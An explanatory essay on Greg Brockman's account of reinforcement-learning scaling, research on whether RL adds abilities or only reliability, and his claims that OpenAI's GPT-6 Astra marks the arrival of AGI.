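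None of this contradicts what he said on TBPN. He told Kantrowitz that every step of the production process "multiplies", and that a better base model learns faster and makes fewer mistakes while it practises. But he also described a conflict that his earlier account left out, in which the stages compete for the same chips. Reinforcement learning and serving customers both consist largely of having the model write answers, and a model that needs twice as much compute to run gets half as many attempts from the same amount of compute. For this reason, he said, OpenAI doesn't necessarily build the largest base model it can.

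In September 2026, Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Asked whether it was a new pre-train, he declined to discuss internal details, so the number is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. It also doesn't determine total compute, which depends on how long the chips ran and how efficiently OpenAI used them as well.

### How fast do the returns shrink?

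Ord examined this in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using the two charts OpenAI published with o1. He needed only ratios, so the missing units don't matter. On the test-time chart, a hundredfold increase in compute raised the model's AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%. On the training chart, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That slope is about half as steep, so reinforcement learning would need about a 10,000-fold increase in compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase at test time.

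Ord argues that developers hardly noticed this because they started with so little reinforcement learning. If pre-training costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning costs a millionth of that, increasing reinforcement learning a millionfold brings the total to just 2 units. The next tenfold increase brings it to 11. Gains that were nearly free in 2024 become extremely expensive once the two stages cost about the same.

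Josh You of Epoch AI reached a similar view of the timing in *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025). OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which You took to refer mainly to the reasoning stage. By You's estimate, tenfold jumps every few months could continue for perhaps a year before reaching the limit of the company's total computing power, which was growing about fourfold a year. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has since said that companies now spend more on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, though according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he was going by what people say on Twitter.

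A weakness of Ord's calculation is that it treats training compute and test-time compute as competing sources of improvement. Reinforcement learning taught o1 to make good use of a long chain of thought, so some of the gain on the test-time chart is due to training. His slopes also come from one model on one exam. They are a decent guide to how much compute it would take to scale up o1's method, but not to what a better method would achieve.

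The most careful public experiment on this is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan, Rishabh Tiwari and colleagues. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on problems with checkable answers and measured the pass rate on similar problems they had held back. The results fitted an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

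Here C is the compute spent, R₀ the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 1, the model has made 91% of the possible gain at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it predicted the result at 100,000 hours well. This partly supports Brockman's case, because it makes reinforcement learning predictable in the way that made pre-training a safe investment. But the curve has a ceiling, which counts against his case.

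He might answer that people can raise the ceiling, and the experiment supports him. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the ceiling, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The programs that generated answers and the ones that trained on them had been computing slightly different probabilities. Brockman described this kind of fault in July 2026 when he said, according to the transcript *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), that whenever something failed to scale as expected, OpenAI found a bug or a mismatch between its mathematics and its code. A larger base model also had a higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This result is the best public evidence for his view that the stages reinforce each other.

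Still, most changes to the recipe made training more efficient without changing the performance ceiling much, and extra compute does not change it at all. Once a curve flattens, further gains require a better base model, a better method or a new set of problems. Brockman's claim that there is "still no wall in sight" holds only if researchers keep finding these. The claim is also hard to refute, because he can attribute any stall to an undiscovered bug.

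In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever predicts that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do, and that progress will depend on research again. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, takes a position between Sutskever's and Brockman's. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he expected pre-training to hit diminishing returns in 2025, but thought the fundamental ideas were already in place. Brockman also told the Sequoia audience that new ideas matter, so the disagreement is largely about how often they will be needed and how deep they must be.

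### Does practice add abilities or only reliability?

A model could improve at mathematics in two quite different ways. It might learn to solve problems that were beyond it, or it might get right every time what it used to get right occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It is the same calculation that explained o1's gain from 10,000 programming submissions, with p for the chance that a single attempt succeeds:

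pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem on any given attempt has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@256 is about 92%. A second model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest scores far higher with one attempt, but the first model scores higher with 92 or more.

Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen, Rui Lu and colleagues found this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt or a few. With many attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training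 had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but had narrowed the range of solutions it tried.

Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On a set of primary-school word problems, they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest problems the base model had solved. They also saw the crossover in programming, where it is much harder to pass the tests by luck.

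This damages Brockman's case less than it may seem to. According to Summify, he said that OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning to make GPT-4 reliable, and pass@1 measures reliability. It is also the score that matters to a customer who has no grader to pick the correct answer out of many. Calling an ability "already present" because it would eventually turn up is also somewhat artificial. A model that succeeds once in a billion tries needs about 700 million attempts for an even chance of success. If training raised that rate to one in two, it would hardly matter that the model could already produce the answer.

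But Yue and colleagues do challenge the idea that reinforcement learning can serve as a source of new data. If a model mostly learns to repeat its best existing work, it should stop producing new material once it can do that work reliably.

Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao, Ximing Lu and colleagues at Nvidia replied that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025) they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. To keep it from settling too early on a few solutions, they penalised it for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which they updated periodically. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. On some mathematics problems, where it was already strong, training hardly widened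 the range of problems it could solve. The starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, however, so it wasn't an ordinary base model.

Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue found a way to reconcile these results in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128, which suggests new ability, only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do. Training on problems the model had mastered only made it more consistent, and problems far out of reach gave it no successes to learn from.

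They also tested whether a skill carries over to a new setting. Ivers quotes Brockman as saying that learning to solve hard mathematics problems and write proofs had turned out to help with competitive programming. In the experiment, reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new context if about 1% of the model's pre-training data involved that context, but not if almost none did. This fits what Brockman told Kantrowitz, that a model gains knowledge in pre-training and practises using it in reinforcement learning. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the 1% figure shouldn't be applied to a system like Astra.

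The choice of practice problems also depends on what can be graded. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI began with mathematics and programming because they have a "perfect verifier", and has been widening the range by having AI models grade work against written criteria. He said poetry, for example, is much harder to grade. A Dota bot could be scored by whether it won, but many of the tasks OpenAI now wants its models to do have no equally dependable score.

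## How have reasoning models shaped Brockman's view of progress towards AGI?

Brockman believed AGI was close long before OpenAI had a reasoning model. At the end of the Cheeky Pint interview, Collison told him that in 2017 he had put AGI two or three years away. Brockman asked, "Did I say that?" and Collison insisted that he had. If Collison remembers correctly, Brockman made this prediction seven years before o1, and it was wrong. Reasoning models later gave him a much more detailed account of how AGI would arrive and some early successes to point to.

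### Level three and the Millennium forecast

In the same conversation, Brockman said AI was "somewhere in level three" of the five levels OpenAI uses to describe progress towards AGI. The levels are, in order, chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. A model like o1 is a reasoner, and an agent goes further by acting on its reasoning, for instance by running programs. Brockman gave no test for moving up a level, so the scale shows the stages he expects but not how much progress remains.

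Brockman said level four was "going to be different" and described it in terms of test-time compute. OpenAI and the software company Oracle were building data centres in Abilene, Texas, and he asked Collison to imagine a whole data centre working on one problem, such as how to cure a specific kind of cancer, perhaps with a robotic laboratory to test its ideas. By comparison, he said, OpenAI was "still on these tiny little computers".

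Collison raised a common criticism, that AI hadn't made a single new advance in mathematics or science. Brockman replied, "Just wait." Collison then asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Brockman had no doubt that AI would solve one, and predicted it would take two to five years. The transcript is undated, but Collison mentions that the chat interface was two and a half years old. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they probably spoke in mid-2025, which would put the forecast between mid-2027 and mid-2030.

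About fifteen months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It showed that in three dimensions, the equations can develop a singularity in finite time, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the effort began on 1 September and used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 AI agents worked on it under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. This is quite close to what Brockman had described to Collison, which was to aim a great deal of computing power at a single question.

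On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced a second solution, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He credited the discovery to "working with Claude", Anthropic's model, in a statement that Yates (2026) quotes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

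Brockman was therefore right that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, though it happened sooner than he predicted. How much of the Navier–Stokes solution was the AI's own idea is disputed. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge had been using on a related one. OpenAI denied it. The dispute matters a lot for credit and somewhat for Collison's question about originality, but not for whether Brockman's forecast came true.

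Brockman had added that once AI could do this, many other things would "definitely be possible". That prediction matters more for AGI, but mathematics is a poor test of it because a computer can check a proof line by line, which isn't possible for most work.

### "70-80% there"

In an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman explained why OpenAI had just shut down its video generator, Sora. He said the video models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from "the core reasoning GPT series", and OpenAI didn't have enough computing power for both. He acknowledged a debate about how far text models could go and whether they could grasp how the world works, but he thought OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question and said "it is going to go to AGI".

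"Text model" is a loose term here, since Brockman includes speech and image generation built on the same GPT design. His main example was a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time before giving it to an OpenAI model, which solved it in 12 hours. That is good evidence that these models can contribute to research, but it falls far short of a definitive answer about AGI, and Brockman was defending a decision to drop a product. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", which seems the more sensible position.

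Brockman said he was "70-80% there" and expected AGI within the next couple of years. He expected it to be "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks but poor at some that people find very basic. He said that deciding where to draw the line for AGI was more of a "vibe" than science, and that five years earlier he would have called the systems of 2026 AGI.

During Musk's court battle with Altman, Brockman said that the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026), apparently a copy of a short post from The Verge. He seemed to imply that, to reach AGI, AI needed better access to people's tools and workplaces at least as much as more intelligence.

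### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI built Astra, which it launched on 3 September 2026, to close that gap. Its headline feature is computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Brockman told reporters that until then people had been "very painstakingly" writing a separate connector for each tool (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). In April, he had told Kantrowitz that an AI able to use a desktop "is really able to do anything that you can do". By that standard, a model that was good at computer use would almost by definition be most of the way to AGI.

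That week he made several versions of the claim, some stronger than others. He was most careful in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch. "In some ways", he said, "we're into the AGI era now", and the model that crosses most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

At the launch briefing he went further, saying "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first such model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model", and he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His plainest statement appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the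 ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026): "For me personally, I do think we're there". Even then, he left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

These statements are Brockman's personal opinion about a threshold he called a "gray, fuzzy thing", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He had expected one big moment that everyone would recognise. He knows about models the public hasn't seen, but he also has a financial interest in OpenAI, which was preparing for a possible $850 billion flotation, according to Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here.

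### Brockman's definitions and the Charter's

OpenAI's Charter, its statement of mission and principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman himself has described different requirements for AGI.

| Definition | What it covers | What AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work | Outperform humans, with a high degree of autonomy |
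| Brockman to Kantrowitz, April 2026 | "Almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer" | Be able to do it |
| Brockman to Stratechery, September 2026 | No stated range of work | Learn from users and adapt to their needs |

The April definition leaves out physical work, which makes up a large part of the economy. It also requires only that AI be able to do a task, while the Charter requires AI to do better than people. But it covers nearly everything people do at a computer, including the tedious and unprofitable parts.

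So a system could meet either definition without meeting the other. An AI that handled every office task about as well as a mediocre clerk would meet Brockman's definition but not the Charter's. The reverse would be true of an AI that outperformed people at most valuable work, including physical work, but couldn't manage many ordinary computer tasks.

For years the definition of AGI also mattered to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. By September 2026 the Stratechery interviewer believed that AGI was no longer part of the agreement, which would make it easier for an OpenAI executive to say that AGI had arrived.

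### From computing power to AGI

Brockman's interviews contain an argument that he tends to give in pieces. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Models perform better as OpenAI spends more computing power on training them and on letting them think.
2. This improvement hasn't stopped, and when one method runs out, researchers find another.
3. What a model learns from mathematics and programming carries over to other kinds of work.
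4. Therefore, this line of models will reach AGI.

Brockman argues for the first step with results going back to Dota, and it is the best supported of the four. His case for the second is mostly historical, and the diminishing returns to reinforcement learning make it less secure. Even if performance never stops rising, it might not reach the level needed for AGI, because the curves fitted to reinforcement learning approach a ceiling without passing it. Brockman assumes that this level lies below any such ceiling, or that researchers will keep raising the ceiling in time.

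The conclusion also assumes that these models lack no essential ability. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that they might lack the ability to learn continuously from experience, as a person does. Current models mostly rely on notes instead. Brockman replied that whether memories are stored in the model's weights or in a "scratchpad" is a detail, as long as the whole system learns and adapts. He added that notes had worked far better than anyone had reason to expect.

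This is a fair answer if AGI is defined by what a system can do. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support it, because software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning greatly raised its score without changing its weights. But the games are short compared with a job. A model that learned a job entirely from notes would eventually have a great many to read, and Brockman offered no evidence about how well the method works over months or years.

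### Does reasoning skill carry over to other work?

The third step accounts for most of the gap between solving the Navier–Stokes problem and doing most people's jobs. Brockman supports it with examples from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. He told Kantrowitz about a colleague in communications who connected Codex to Slack and email and used it to sort through feedback. Kantrowitz had heard of someone using Codex to edit video, and it wrote its own plugin for the editing program. Brockman concluded that the underlying technology is "mostly not about code at all" and mostly about solving problems.

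He gave Stratechery a more interesting example. During 2026 OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written "skills", instructions that show models how the company likes things done. With Astra, several of these made performance worse, because the model could find better approaches than those in the instructions. If that holds up, it is a good sign of general ability. But OpenAI trains its models on many kinds of work and text, so none of these cases can show that the skill came from mathematics or programming.

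The best counterexample comes from Brockman's own history of Codex. OpenAI "always had the best numbers" in programming competitions, he told Kantrowitz, but it lagged in everyday programming until it built messier training environments in 2025. Competitive and everyday programming are closely related skills. If moving from one to the other took special training, moving from mathematics to, say, managing a difficult client probably does too.

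Brockman seems to accept much of this, since he credits progress on open-ended problems to OpenAI being able to grade a wider range of work. If OpenAI can give its models good practice in every important kind of work, they don't need to carry over much skill from mathematics, but OpenAI does need trustworthy graders. When Kantrowitz asked why AI hadn't yet produced creative leaps in every field, Brockman pointed to the difficulty of grading and to people not yet using everything the models can do.

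Astra's scores at launch were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The previous model scored 65.7% on the same part of OSWorld and took about twice as long per task. The OSWorld result is more relevant to Brockman's April definition. A model that fails more than a quarter of a set of computer tasks can't yet do "almost any" of them, unless the tasks are unusually hard or the test is faulty. TechSpot noted that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, behind several Claude models. That isn't evidence against Astra being AGI, but it makes calling Astra the first AGI a bit arbitrary.

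### How the models do at real work

Test scores are limited evidence for a claim like Brockman's, as a critic told ACS, because each test measures a particular thing. Economic results are more direct evidence. On Cheeky Pint, Brockman recalled an OpenAI board member who doubted in 2018 that AGI was near because, if it were, AI would already be producing massive economic value. He thought the criticism was fair for 2018 but said the situation was "starting to change".

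In September 2026 he cited further evidence of progress, telling Stratechery that revenue per employee at OpenAI and similar businesses was "off the charts" compared with any earlier business. He also said that computer use was already transforming work inside OpenAI. High revenue per employee shows that customers will pay for AI, but not that AI can do a whole job, and it leaves out the cost of computing power.

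His examples from individual work are more specific. He told Kantrowitz about a website that had taken him months to build when he was learning to code. Reproducing it with AI took about four hours and several prompts during 2025, and only one prompt that December. An engineer he works with closely couldn't get earlier models to do low-level systems programming. By April 2026, the engineer could give an AI a design document and get back working code that the AI had measured and improved itself. These gains are large, but both are in programming, and Brockman chose which successes to describe.

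He was more cautious about the automated AI researcher that OpenAI planned for that autumn. He compared it to a junior researcher, who will probably go down an unhelpful path if left alone too long, and he expected people to review its work and set its direction. An AI that needs this much supervision would not meet the Charter's definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous" systems. When Astra came out five months later, Fried wrote that nobody yet knew how well it would handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors.

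Brockman said in April that AGI would be jagged, which is a reasonable reply to complaints about weak spots. A system doesn't have to be equally good at everything, and people aren't either. This reply works for a model that is brilliant at mathematics and merely adequate at spreadsheets, but less well for one that can't do spreadsheets, because his April definition was about the "floor of tasks", the things AI can be relied on to do. Chollet had used much the same reasoning to deny that o3 was AGI, since it failed at easy puzzles.
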